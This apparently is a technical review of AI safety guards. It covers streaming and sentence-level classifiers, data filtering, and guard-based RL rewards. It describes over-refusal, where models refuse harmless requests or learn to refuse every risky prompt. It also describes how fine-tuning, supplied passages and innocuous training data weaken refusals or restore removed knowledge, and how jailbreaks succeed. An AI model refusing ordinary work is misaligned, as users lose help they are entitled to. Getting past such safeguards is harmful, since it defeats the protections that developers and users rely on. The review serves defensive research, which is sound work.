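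Running a generative classifier during generation is practical if the developer caches earlier work and checks in batches. Streaming classifiers of the same size still use less compute, and probes use even less.

### How long the user waits

How much computation a guard needs and how long the user waits are separate problems. For example, a main model that writes 40 tokens a second takes four seconds to write a 160-token reply. If the product holds back the whole reply until a guard has checked it, the user waits those four seconds plus the time for the check. With a guard that takes 36 milliseconds per check, a faster guard would hardly shorten the wait.

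SentGuard, Yu and colleagues' guard, holds back each sentence until the text so far passes its check. Meanwhile, the main model writes the next sentence. In their data, a "sentence" is a short stretch between punctuation marks, about ten tokens on average. If the main model writes 40 tokens a second, the first sentence appears after about 0.25 seconds plus the time for the check.

Yu and colleagues estimated the further delay by replaying responses at different speeds. If the main model stops and waits for each of the 16 checks, at 36 milliseconds each, the user waits an extra 576 milliseconds. If the model keeps writing during the checks, only the last one adds delay, which is 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the main model writes sentences faster than the guard can check them, and the extra delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. A real service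 with many users at once could be slower than this simulation.

A guard that scores every token needs no buffer if it is fast enough. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) timed several streaming guards, including the paper's own StreamGuard, at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. Even the slowest time was slightly shorter than Llama 3 8B needs to write a token, so the product can usually block the reply before another token appears.

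### Where the first flag falls

A fast guard may still stop a reply at the wrong place. The Qwen team tested this on 813 harmful responses in which annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. The streaming variant's first flag fell inside the marked sentence in nearly 86% of them. On 569 responses that included reasoning, it detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases. (The Qwen team's wording leaves open whether the 128 tokens count from the start of the text or from the onset.)

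The 86% is weaker evidence than it appears. Kavumba and colleagues found that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the same 813 responses. A guard that flagged every response immediately would therefore score about 91%, higher than Qwen's score. The set also contains no safe responses, so false alarms don't lower the score.

Comparing the two papers gives a rough idea of how often the guard flags a response early, meaning before the marked sentence. Kavumba and colleagues counted a flag as on time if it came at any point up to the end of the marked sentence. By that measure, Qwen's streaming models were on time in 88% to 91% of responses, depending on size and mode. The Qwen team's figure of 86% excludes flags that came before the marked sentence, so the difference of 2 to 5 points should consist of early flags. Only 9% of the responses have a sentence before the marked one, so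 the guard seems to have flagged early in between a fifth and a little over half of the responses where it could. This estimate mixes figures from two papers and rests on about 70 responses, but it suggests that early flags are common.

Fang and colleagues based their finding that Qwen's guard and the Streaming Content Monitor stop too early on a sample of 300 responses in which the harmful passages were easy to locate. Annotators marked the individual tokens with explicitly harmful content. For each guard, the researchers recorded the position of the first flag as a share of the response's length. NExT-Guard's flags closely followed the annotators' pattern, while the other two guards placed far more of theirs near the beginning.

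Both results can be true of the same guard. For example, a 50-token response might have a 25-token first sentence in which the harmful words start at token 18. If a guard flags token 3, the Qwen team would count a hit because that token is in the marked sentence. Fang and colleagues would place the flag at 6% of the response and the harm at 36%, so the guard would be 15 tokens early.

Fang and colleagues' comparison has its own weakness because it pools all the responses. Suppose the harm begins 20% of the way through one response and 80% of the way through another. A guard that flagged the first at 80% and the second at 20% would match the annotators' distribution perfectly but be wrong both times. Fang and colleagues give no average error per response, so NExT-Guard's accuracy on individual responses remains uncertain. Pooling less easily explains a systematic shift towards the beginning,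 and the evidence favours their claim that the other two guards tend to flag harm early.

When a guard stops a dangerous response 15 tokens early, the user loses nothing of value. Early firing does harm when the same tendency makes the guard stop a safe response. Measured rates of this error vary widely with the test. Kavumba and colleagues found that Qwen's 8B streaming variant, in strict mode, flagged 4.6% of the safe replies in XSTest. Yu and colleagues found that the 8B streaming variant flagged 15.3% of the safe replies in SafeRLHF.

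### Stopping at the onset or on a forecast

Researchers also disagree about where a guard should stop a reply. The Qwen team trains its guard to stop where the harmful content begins. Kavumba and colleagues argue for stopping earlier, when the text is heading towards harm.

Both groups start from rollouts. For StreamGuard, Kavumba and colleagues cut a response off after a given token, had four language models write four continuations each, and used Qwen3Guard to score how harmful each completed response was. The average of the 16 scores is the target for that token:

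target = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₆) / 16.

StreamGuard learns to predict this number from the text so far. At the last token, the target is the response's actual label, because nothing remains to forecast.

StreamGuard and Qwen's method differ when most of the rollouts are harmful but the text so far is not. In the earlier example of the neighbour's lock, Qwen's method labels the announcement of three methods as safe, although 90% of the rollouts from that point are harmful. StreamGuard keeps a target of about 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would stop the reply there, before the instructions begin. The forecast also depends on the prompt. If an apprentice locksmith had asked, more of the continuations should be harmless, so the target should be lower.

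On the 813 harmful responses, the two 8B guards compared as follows:

| Guard | Flagged by the end of the marked sentence | Flagged later | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict mode | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

The 8B StreamGuard misses fewer harmful responses than Qwen's guard without raising more false alarms (it flags 4.5% of XSTest's safe replies, against Qwen's 4.6%). The advantage is less clear in smaller models, where the 3B StreamGuard wrongly flags 6.0% and Qwen's 4B guard 4.9%. On six ordinary sets of responses, the 8B StreamGuard averages an F1 of 81.9, between Qwen's streaming variant at 80.4 and its generative variant at 83.6. Some of the gain over Qwen may come from the training data, since StreamGuard was trained on the training portions of several datasets it was tested on.

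A forecasting guard will sometimes stop a reply that would have turned out safe. The reply might mention a dangerous method to warn against it, or the main model might refuse halfway through. How often this happens depends on which models write the rollouts. With rollouts from Llama 3 8B alone, StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the harmful responses on time and had a false-positive rate of 5.2%. With rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B alone, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. A developer will be protecting a different model, and if that model is more cautious, it will turn away from harmful content more often than the rollouts predict.

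How the 16 scores are combined also affects the results. When Kavumba and colleagues used the most harmful score as the target, on-time flags rose to 95.1%, but false alarms on XSTest rose to 6.8%. With the least harmful score, the figures fell to 82.5% and 4.1%. Judging the versions on timing alone would therefore favour the one with the most false alarms.

Forecasting has a practical advantage in training because the targets belong to pieces of text rather than to one model's tokens, so the researchers could reuse them for models that divide text differently. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way missed only 3.5% of the harmful responses. Labelling every eighth token worked about as well as labelling every token, and it requires about 600 continuations for a 300-token response instead of 4,800.

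### Using a forecast to confirm a flag

Wang and colleagues use a forecast for the opposite purpose, to prevent unnecessary stops. Their system, FreoStream, starts with Qwen's 0.6B streaming guard. When the guard flags a token, the system runs a verifier, which is the same model with a small set of added weights. The verifier writes a short prediction of what comes next, reasons about the text and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the reply only if both the guard and the verifier label it unsafe.

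If a sentence about overdoses leads up to advice on prevention, the streaming guard may flag the word "overdose", but the verifier can predict the advice and let the reply continue. With GPT-4o as the main model, Wang and colleagues measured an average over-refusal rate of 7.2% with the verifier and 28.7% without it. The jailbreak success rate was only slightly higher with the verifier, at 12.5% compared with 12.0%, so the verifier overruled very few correct flags. FreoStream also refused fewer harmless requests than Qwen's much larger 8B streaming guard (11.4%). With DeepSeek-R1 as the main model, the verifier reduced over-refusal by less, from 20.9% to 9.4%.

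The main weakness is the delay in blocking harmful replies. The main model keeps writing while the verifier reasons for up to 1,024 tokens. Unless the product holds text back during that time, the user can read harmful text that the streaming guard has already flagged. Wang and colleagues report a total running time close to that of the original guard, but this doesn't measure how much harmful text reaches the user before the block. The verifier also can't catch a harmful reply that the streaming guard never flags.

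To reduce such misses, Wang and colleagues retrained the streaming guard. Each training step changes the weights in a direction called the gradient. They calculated one gradient from the reasoning data and another from token safety labels, and kept only the part of the reasoning gradient that lay along the safety gradient:

update = g_safety + λ × c × g_safety.

Here c measures how closely the two gradients agree, and λ is a constant. As written, the update always points in the same direction as g_safety, so the reasoning data can change only the size of the step. The retrained guard did cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 17.1% to about 12.5%. Its training data included prompts rewritten as jailbreaks, which may explain the improvement better than the reasoning does.

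### Stopping at the end of a sentence

Yu and colleagues object to judging single tokens because a token carries too little meaning for a stable verdict. SentGuard waits for the end of a sentence and hides it in a buffer until the check is complete. A token-level guard without a buffer may display the first half of a harmful sentence before detecting the harm.

SentGuard is a 4-billion-parameter language model that writes out its verdict. Yu and colleagues trained it on 62,000 complete and partial conversations. The partial ones end at sentence boundaries, and for unsafe responses they took more examples from around the sentence where the harm first appears. The guard also has an "uncertain" label, and developers can set their product to either stop or keep monitoring when it appears.

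Training on partial text as well as complete conversations raised the share of unsafe responses that SentGuard caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7% on WildGuardTest. Over all five test sets, it caught an average of 90.5% and flagged 7.4% of safe responses, beating Qwen's 8B streaming variant on both measures. On complete responses, its average F1 was 88.7, about the same as the 88.5 of Qwen's 8B generative variant. This is good evidence that a generative classifier can work during generation if it is trained on unfinished text.

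The measure of early detection is less convincing. It counts how many unsafe responses the guard flags within a given number of sentences, wherever the harm begins, so a guard scores better if it flags them before any harmful text appears. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard stopped after an average of 4.7% of the response and saved about 451 tokens, which implies that it typically stopped a response of about 470 tokens after 22. Many replies are still in their introduction at that point. SentGuard may often be predicting harm from the prompt and the tone of the opening, although it was designed to react to evidence in the text.

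It typically errs by stopping between two sentences that belong together, such as a quoted slogan and its rebuttal. On SafeRLHF it flagged 15.2% of the safe responses, about as many as Qwen's streaming variant. Text with little punctuation, such as code, could also sit in the buffer for a long time before the guard runs.

### Retrying instead of stopping

When the guard flags a reply, the product can roll it back instead of ending it. The Qwen team tested CARE, a rollback system, using its 4B streaming guard and Qwen3-4B as the main model, mostly on harmful prompts. A larger Qwen model judged the final replies.

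| Setting | Judged safe without CARE | Judged safe with CARE | Average extra tokens of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 47.5% | 85.7% | 70 |
| With reasoning | 43.8% | 72.0% | 101 |

At 40 tokens a second, the rollbacks would add an average of about 1.8 seconds without reasoning and 2.5 seconds with it, based on a test full of harmful prompts. Ordinary users would trigger far fewer rollbacks, but they would still notice the 40-token buffer, which delays the start of every reply by a second at that speed.

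The improvement is large, but more than a quarter of the replies with reasoning were still judged unsafe. WildGuard rated more replies safe, 95.7% without reasoning and 88.9% with it, so the choice of judge accounts for some of the remaining failures. The larger Qwen model also scored the quality of the replies, which rose from 50.0 to 66.4 without reasoning and from 58.1 to 67.8 with it. Because the same model judged both safety and quality, a preference for safe replies could have raised both scores. The experiment did not test ending the reply at the first flag, or using a generative guard in the same position. It shows that streaming flags are good enough to guide a rollback, but not that they guide one better than sentence-level checks would.

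Retrying also reduces the harm done by a mistaken early flag. A false alarm in CARE causes a short wait, and the user may well get an equally good answer on the second attempt, whereas in a product that ends the conversation the user loses a useful answer. A developer with a rollback system can therefore accept a more sensitive guard.

### Which design suits which use

A generative classifier is the better choice when nobody is waiting for the result, such as when sorting stored conversations. It needs only one pass through each text and is usually two or three points more accurate on responses. It is also the better choice for a product with very short replies, where holding back the whole reply delays it by only a fraction of a second.

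For live chat, a streaming classifier of at least 4 billion parameters loses little accuracy and needs much less compute than repeated checks. A sentence buffer is a good alternative if the product must never display half of a harmful instruction and can tolerate a slightly slower start. It also suits companies that write their own policies, because a generative guard can take the policy as input, but such a company should measure false alarms on unfinished text before relying on a guard trained only on complete responses. Where a missed case would be very serious, the evidence from Anthropic supports running a check that takes little compute on everything, then a stronger classifier on whatever it flags.

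Settling the dispute over timing would take a better test than any of these papers used. The harm should begin at many different points across the responses, rather than nearly always in the first sentence. Each harmful response should be paired with a harmless one that has the same opening, so that a guard can't do well by reacting to the opening alone. Several annotators would mark where the harm begins, and the researchers would set every guard's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on the harmless responses. They could then report, for each harmful response, how many tokens separate the guard's flag from the start of the harm and how much harmful text the user sees.

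To judge a forecasting guard, the researchers would also need to know what the protected model would have written if the guard hadn't stopped it. They could let the model continue from each flagged point, perhaps 20 times, and have people label the results. An early stop would be justified if 19 of the 20 continuations became harmful, but if only 8 did, the guard would be blocking replies that usually turn out safe.

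## Removing toxic training data, or keeping some of it

Cleaning training data with a guard that reads the complete text would take a lot of compute. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and about six to train on it. Running an 8-billion-parameter guard over all the text used to train a 7-billion-parameter model would therefore add almost 40% to the compute used for training.

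The main experiments on filtering used keyword lists, small text classifiers or general language models instead of guards such as Llama Guard. They are good evidence of how removing toxic text affects a model, but weaker evidence of how well a guard would find that text.

### Where the cleaning happens

Pretraining data is by far the largest body of text to filter. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered it in two stages to save compute, aiming to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to extract technical terms from documents on the subject, then searched every pretraining document for those terms. The search cleared more than 91% of the documents, so ModernBERT, a small text classifier, only had to read the rest. The classifier stage used 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

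Companies seldom explain this step in such detail. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful pretraining text, but that none had said precisely what they filtered, how they did it, or how well it worked. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed sensitive personal data and sexual or similar content from the corpus. It leaves detection of individual harms to future models.

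Fine-tuning examples suit a guard much better. They are usually pairs of prompts and responses, the format that guards train on, and there are far fewer of them. Liu and colleagues measured 64 milliseconds per item for Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, so labelling 100,000 examples at that speed would take less than two hours.

The third place is synthetic data, where a developer generates several answers to each prompt and keeps the good ones. For Beam, Reflection AI gave a model the company's safety policy and had it write several answers to each request. A general language model then discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. A guard that labels both harm and refusal, such as WildGuard or Qwen3Guard-Gen, could do the same job. Developers can also use a guard to choose prompts for reinforcement learning.

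### Why most flagged items may be harmless

Suppose a training set has a million examples, of which 1% are toxic. A guard with a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 2% would sort them like this:

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and removed | 8,500 | 19,800 | 28,300 |
| Kept | 1,500 | 970,200 | 971,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Filtering lowers the toxic share of the training data from 1% to about 0.15%, but only 30% of the removed examples are toxic. The guard's F1 on this data is 0.44. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless items, the same guard would have a precision of 98% and an F1 of 0.91.

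Checking the flagged items a second time helps a lot, and it takes little compute because there are only 28,300 of them. If a stronger classifier cleared 90% of the harmless ones and confirmed 95% of the toxic ones, the developer would remove 8,075 toxic examples and 1,980 harmless ones, for a precision of 80%. O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar effect in the last phase of their training data, where the keyword search alone would have removed 9.36% of the documents and adding ModernBERT cut that to 4.96%.

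Losing 2% of the harmless data can matter because the losses are rarely spread evenly. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used several small language models to score web pages for safety. One gave a page about home-made robotic sunglasses 4 out of 5 for danger, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Another flagged Christmas worksheets for kindergarten as involving illegal activity. Errors can also be concentrated in one subject. Reflection AI found that a standard set of quality filters, which have nothing to do with safety, would have removed 80–88% of the mathematics, code and science text that it had selected from the web. A developer should check what a filter removes from each subject, as well as how much it removes overall.

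Guards may also miss most of what a data filter should catch. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), then tested Llama Guard 3 on them. It found 10% of the pages that scored 1 or more and 26% of those that scored 3 or more. Their own filter found 95% and 75%, respectively. It takes the higher of two scores, one from a small classifier built on an embedding model (which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning) and one from Qwen 2.5 7B, a general language model.

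Much of this gap comes from a difference in policy. On this scale a page scores 1 for a mild swear word and 2 for amateur financial advice, neither of which Llama Guard is meant to catch. The test also reports only recall for Llama Guard, and the researchers' filter gets its high recall partly by flagging many safe pages. Even so, a developer can't assume that a guard trained on conversations will work on web pages.

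### What to do with a flagged item

The simplest choice is to delete the whole document, but this is wasteful when only a small part of it is a problem. For example, a developer removing medical knowledge from training data would lose a long travel article because of one paragraph on treating malaria.

Masking acts on individual tokens instead. Rathi and Radford tried two versions in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). In one, the model reads the flagged tokens but gets no training signal for predicting them. In the other, a placeholder replaces those tokens, so the model never sees them. The first keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something from the flagged tokens.

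A developer can also rewrite the text. Maini and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to turn moderately unsafe pages into lessons, podcasts and conversations that keep the facts and explain why the subject is sensitive. For example, a bare web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into short articles on the ethics behind the refusal.

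Finally, the developer can keep the original text and add a warning. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length. The model learns to predict the marker near harmful content. When the model writes an answer, the software compares several continuations at each step and drops the half most likely to lead to the marker.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

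The best evidence for deleting data concerns specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they deleted every document flagged by the keyword search, 8.42% of the pretraining documents, without using the classifier. On a test of biology knowledge related to weapons, this model did no better than chance when it had to rate each answer separately. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

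They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtering withstood this for up to 10,000 training steps, while safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can switch off an external guard. An attacker with enough good text could presumably train for longer, but collecting that text is expensive. The public dataset and tests used for this experiment cost more than $200,000 to make.

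However, when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it as well as any other model did. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of the subject helped, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed it from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their classifier has 224 million parameters and labels each token as medical or not. It reached an F1 of 0.894 on web text.

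The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model did. For the largest model, replacing medical tokens with a placeholder was equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for deleting whole documents. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with little or no loss on other subjects. Filtering also worked better as models grew, but these models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers warn that a much larger one might learn from the few examples the filter misses.

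Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and found that even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They also found that a poor classifier can still work if the developer lowers its threshold, removes far more text and trains a larger model on what remains. For the million examples above, that would mean accepting a precision well below 30% to catch some of the 1,500 missed examples.

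A typical guard would be a poor filter for removing a subject from training data. A scientific paper about viruses breaks no rule in most safety policies, so a guard should label it safe. A developer who wants to remove a subject needs a classifier for it, or a guard that accepts a custom policy and has been tested on text about that subject.

### Rewriting toxic text instead of deleting it

For toxic text, the results suggest the opposite. Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same web data. They gave each model ordinary safety training, then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The table shows the share of harmful requests that still succeeded after the fine-tuning.

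| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten versions of pages scoring 1–3 | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with articles on ethics | 20.0% |
| The full method, with warning markers in training and generation | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest pages produced a slightly worse model than not filtering at all. The researchers think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it.

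That may be right, but the filter removed more than toxic text. It kept only pages with a score of 0, so it also removed pages with mild swearing or unqualified medical advice. The experiment didn't include a model trained on everything except the pages scoring 4 or 5, which is closer to what a developer would do with a guard. The five-point rise is also small next to the gains from adding new material, and those gains show that refusals and explanations help, not that leaving toxic text as it is helps. Until the last row, the improved models were trained on rewritten versions of the unsafe pages, without the originals.

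The classifier that produced these scores was trained on 10,000 examples. The paper calls them "expert-annotated" in one line, but its abstract says GPT-4 labelled them.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) argues more directly for keeping toxic text. According to Rathi and Radford, it found that models trained on less toxic data were worse at recognising whether new text was toxic. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack through their prompts than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. The proposed reason, similar to Maini and colleagues', is that a model has to represent toxicity clearly before training can teach the model to avoid it.

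Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, found another reason to doubt that deleting data works well. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a given behaviour, to find the documents most responsible for toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Deleting up to 10% of the training data, starting with the most influential documents, reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. Toxicity seems to come from small contributions from a great many documents.

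They got much better results by keeping the toxic tokens and training the model against them:

L = −Σ_other log P(token) + λ Σ_toxic log P(token).

The first sum is the normal training loss, and reducing it makes ordinary tokens more probable. The second has the opposite sign, so reducing the loss makes toxic tokens less probable. The researchers set λ to 1 and penalised only 2% of the tokens, and toxicity fell by a factor of up to 10. The toxicity classifier Detoxify helped to select the toxic examples and also scored the final models, so part of this improvement may be specific to that classifier.

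### When to introduce the rewritten text

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used Maini and colleagues' data to study timing. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, beginning with only the safest pages. Depending on the model, they added the rewritten text, refusals and markers at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

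Under ordinary text generation, before any further training, the model never trained on this material was the least safe of the four, and the models that first got it 20% or 60% of the way through training were the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. When the software also used the markers to steer generation, including the material from the beginning worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the markers meant. However, steered models were much harder to attack with computer-optimised jailbreaks if the material had been introduced at 20% or 60%.

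Models that started on the new material later also saw less of it in total, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that the models that saw the most of it were not always the safest, which suggests that timing itself matters. Their recommendation depends on how the developer will generate text, and they tested only one size of model.

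The results also support the argument that deleting sensitive pages loses useful facts. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the model trained with rewritten text from the start scored 12.7%, and the one trained only on the safest pages scored 6.0%. But in Maini and colleagues' earlier experiment, the model trained only on the safest pages scored 34.6%, slightly above the 33.3% of the one trained with rewritten text, refusals and ethics articles. Two experiments with such similar data should agree on the direction of the effect, so it remains unclear how much knowledge deletion loses, if any.

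### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these findings. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, and a model that isn't trained on them can't infer it. Tendencies, such as writing insults or going along with harmful requests, don't require precise knowledge and can emerge from ordinary text. Deleting documents should therefore prevent a model from acquiring the knowledge but do much less to prevent the tendencies. They present this as speculation, but the other experiments allow a partial test.

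When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on harmless Wikipedia articles, the missing biology knowledge did not return. But when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on mathematics, which is also harmless, the success rate of harmful requests rose from near zero to 43.8% in the model trained only on the safest pages. Deleting unsafe text had not removed the tendency to comply, which safety training had hidden. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked some of Maini and colleagues' filtered models by fine-tuning them, and found that these models did not consistently resist the attacks better than unfiltered ones. Similarly, Coalson and colleagues found that deleting the most influential documents barely reduced toxicity.

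If the reconciliation is right, removing knowledge should not make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused about twice as many medical questions as an unfiltered model, and refused ordinary questions about as often. It apparently only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than distinguishing toxic uses of common words from harmless ones.

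However, the model trained with whole documents deleted did badly on the same test and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. That result doesn't follow from the distinction between knowledge and tendencies, because both models had lost the same kind of knowledge. It evidently matters how a developer removes the text, as well as what the text is about.

The studies also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to biology questions, while Maini and colleagues counted harmful requests that succeeded. A model that was willing to help with a weapon but didn't know how would look safe in the first study and unsafe in the second. The evidence on tendencies comes from models of under 3 billion parameters, and two of the main studies share most of their authors and data. Some harmful abilities don't fit either category. Writing a convincing scam,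 for example, takes skill that a model can learn from ordinary advertising and correspondence.

A better test would start with three copies of one corpus. Researchers would remove a scientific subject from the first, hateful text from the second and both from the third, using equally accurate classifiers, and train a model of the same size on each. They would give every model the same safety training and the same attacks, and measure how accurately it answers factual questions and how often it complies with harmful requests.

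For now, a reasonable working rule for pretraining is to delete text on a narrow subject that few users need, but to rewrite moderately hateful or violent text and turn the worst of it into refusals. For hateful or violent text in general, this has better support than deleting everything a classifier flags.

### Fine-tuning examples that look harmless

The rule doesn't carry over to fine-tuning, where a few examples can change a model's tendency and removing the right ones can preserve it. A guard can remove plainly harmful answers, but ordinary instruction data can also weaken a model's refusals, which is a harder problem.

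Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, using Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with 3.5% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. After fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples from Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions, it complied with 18.5%. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples that the researchers' method ranked most damaging, it complied with 39%.

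Their method, LARF, relies on the model that the developer is about to fine-tune. It first finds the layer that affects refusals most, by slightly strengthening or weakening each layer and counting how often the model refuses. It then records the average internal state at that layer for a set of harmful requests with refusals, and for the same requests with harmful answers. Each training example gets the score

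score = similarity to harmful answers − similarity to refusals.

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores. This took half an hour for all of Alpaca. The benefit in realistic use was modest and depended on the subject. For a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on programming examples, 22% of harmful requests succeeded with LARF's filtering and 28% with a random selection. For mathematics, the figures were 18% and 18.75%.

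Li and colleagues argue that guards such as Llama Guard can't identify innocuous training examples that damage a model, because they are designed to flag clearly harmful content. A guard is right to pass an innocuous everyday answer, since the answer breaks no safety policy. The damage depends on how training on that answer changes a particular model.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found in November 2026 that examples with little effect on their own can do harm as part of a larger training set. So a developer who has screened every example still needs to test the fine-tuned model and compare its refusals with those from before fine-tuning.

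## Using a guard's verdict as a reward

A guard can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning by judging a chat model's answers to risky prompts. The main difficulty is that a refusal is almost always safe, so rewarding safety alone can teach the model to refuse every risky prompt.

### One training step

Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which Zheng and colleagues used to train their guard, or a close relative of it. Here the guard stays fixed and the chat model learns, often from eight answers to each prompt. As before, answers that beat the group's average reward become more likely and the others less likely. The full calculation also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary, to give each answer's advantage:

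advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Two limits keep each update small. First, with the typical settings used in *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), there is no further gain from raising a good answer's probability more than 20% above what it was when the model wrote the answer, or from lowering a bad answer's probability more than 20% below. Second, a small penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a frozen copy of itself.

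Separate safety scores are older than guard models. *Safe RLHF* (2023) collected people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately and balanced the two during training. It used a "cost model" to score harm, and an answer counted as safe if its cost was 0 or less. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a weakness called "safety compensation", which arises because training limits only the average cost. If two answers have costs of −4 and 3, the average is −0.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second answer is unsafe.

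OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, relied less on human comparisons. A language model checked each answer against short statements about how the model being trained should behave, such as that a refusal should not be judgmental, and the results became part of the reward.

### Qwen's guard-only and hybrid rewards

The Qwen team tested two rewards based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen. The guard-only reward depends on nothing but safety:

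- 1 if the model's reasoning and its final answer are both safe
- 0 otherwise.

A controversial verdict counts as not safe. The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score, H, from a separate model called WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

- min(−10, H) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- min(−5, H) if the answer is a refusal
- H in all other cases.

The function "min" takes the lower of two numbers, so an unsafe answer can never get more than −10, however useful it is. The guard detects the refusals as well as the unsafe text. (The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't specify how the hybrid reward treats controversial answers.)

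Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house, and the model writes four answers. One gives lock-picking instructions, one refuses, and the other two suggest lawful alternatives and have helpfulness scores of 3 and 1.

| Answer | Guard-only reward | Advantage | Hybrid reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe instructions | 0 | −1.73 | −10 | −1.42 |
| Refusal | 1 | +0.58 | −5 | −0.44 |
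| Safe, helpfulness 3 | 1 | +0.58 | 3 | +1.12 |
| Safe, helpfulness 1 | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.73 |

The guard-only rewards average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.433, so the refusal's advantage is (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = 0.58. The hybrid rewards average −2.75 with a standard deviation of 5.12, so the refusal's advantage is (−5 + 2.75) / 5.12 = −0.44. Training therefore makes the refusal more likely under the guard-only reward and less likely under the hybrid reward.

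In this group, the guard-only reward doesn't favour the refusal over the two safe answers. Over many prompts, though, refusing is a more reliable way to get a reward of 1 than answering, because a longer answer has more chances to include something the guard flags.

The hybrid reward doesn't always discourage refusals. If the other three answers had all been unsafe, the rewards would be −10, −10, −10 and −5, and the refusal's advantage would be +1.73. A refusal scores better than an unsafe answer and worse than a safe, helpful one, so training discourages the model from refusing a prompt only once it can sometimes write a safe answer to it.

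### Prompts that teach nothing

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, each reward equals the average and every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing from that prompt, and the compute spent on the answers is wasted. Before training, the Qwen team therefore had the model write eight answers to each prompt and dropped the prompt if all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe.

The filter mostly keeps prompts that the model handles inconsistently. If the model answers a prompt safely half the time, there is less than a 1% chance that all eight answers will get the same verdict. If it answers safely 95% of the time, the chance is 66%.

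Lee and colleagues tried the opposite selection in a fine-tuning experiment. Following an earlier method, they had a model write five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe, which favoured prompts the model already handled well. Qwen3-8B's "safety average", the mean of three harmful-response rates and one over-refusal rate, rose from 19.6% to 21.3% (lower is better).

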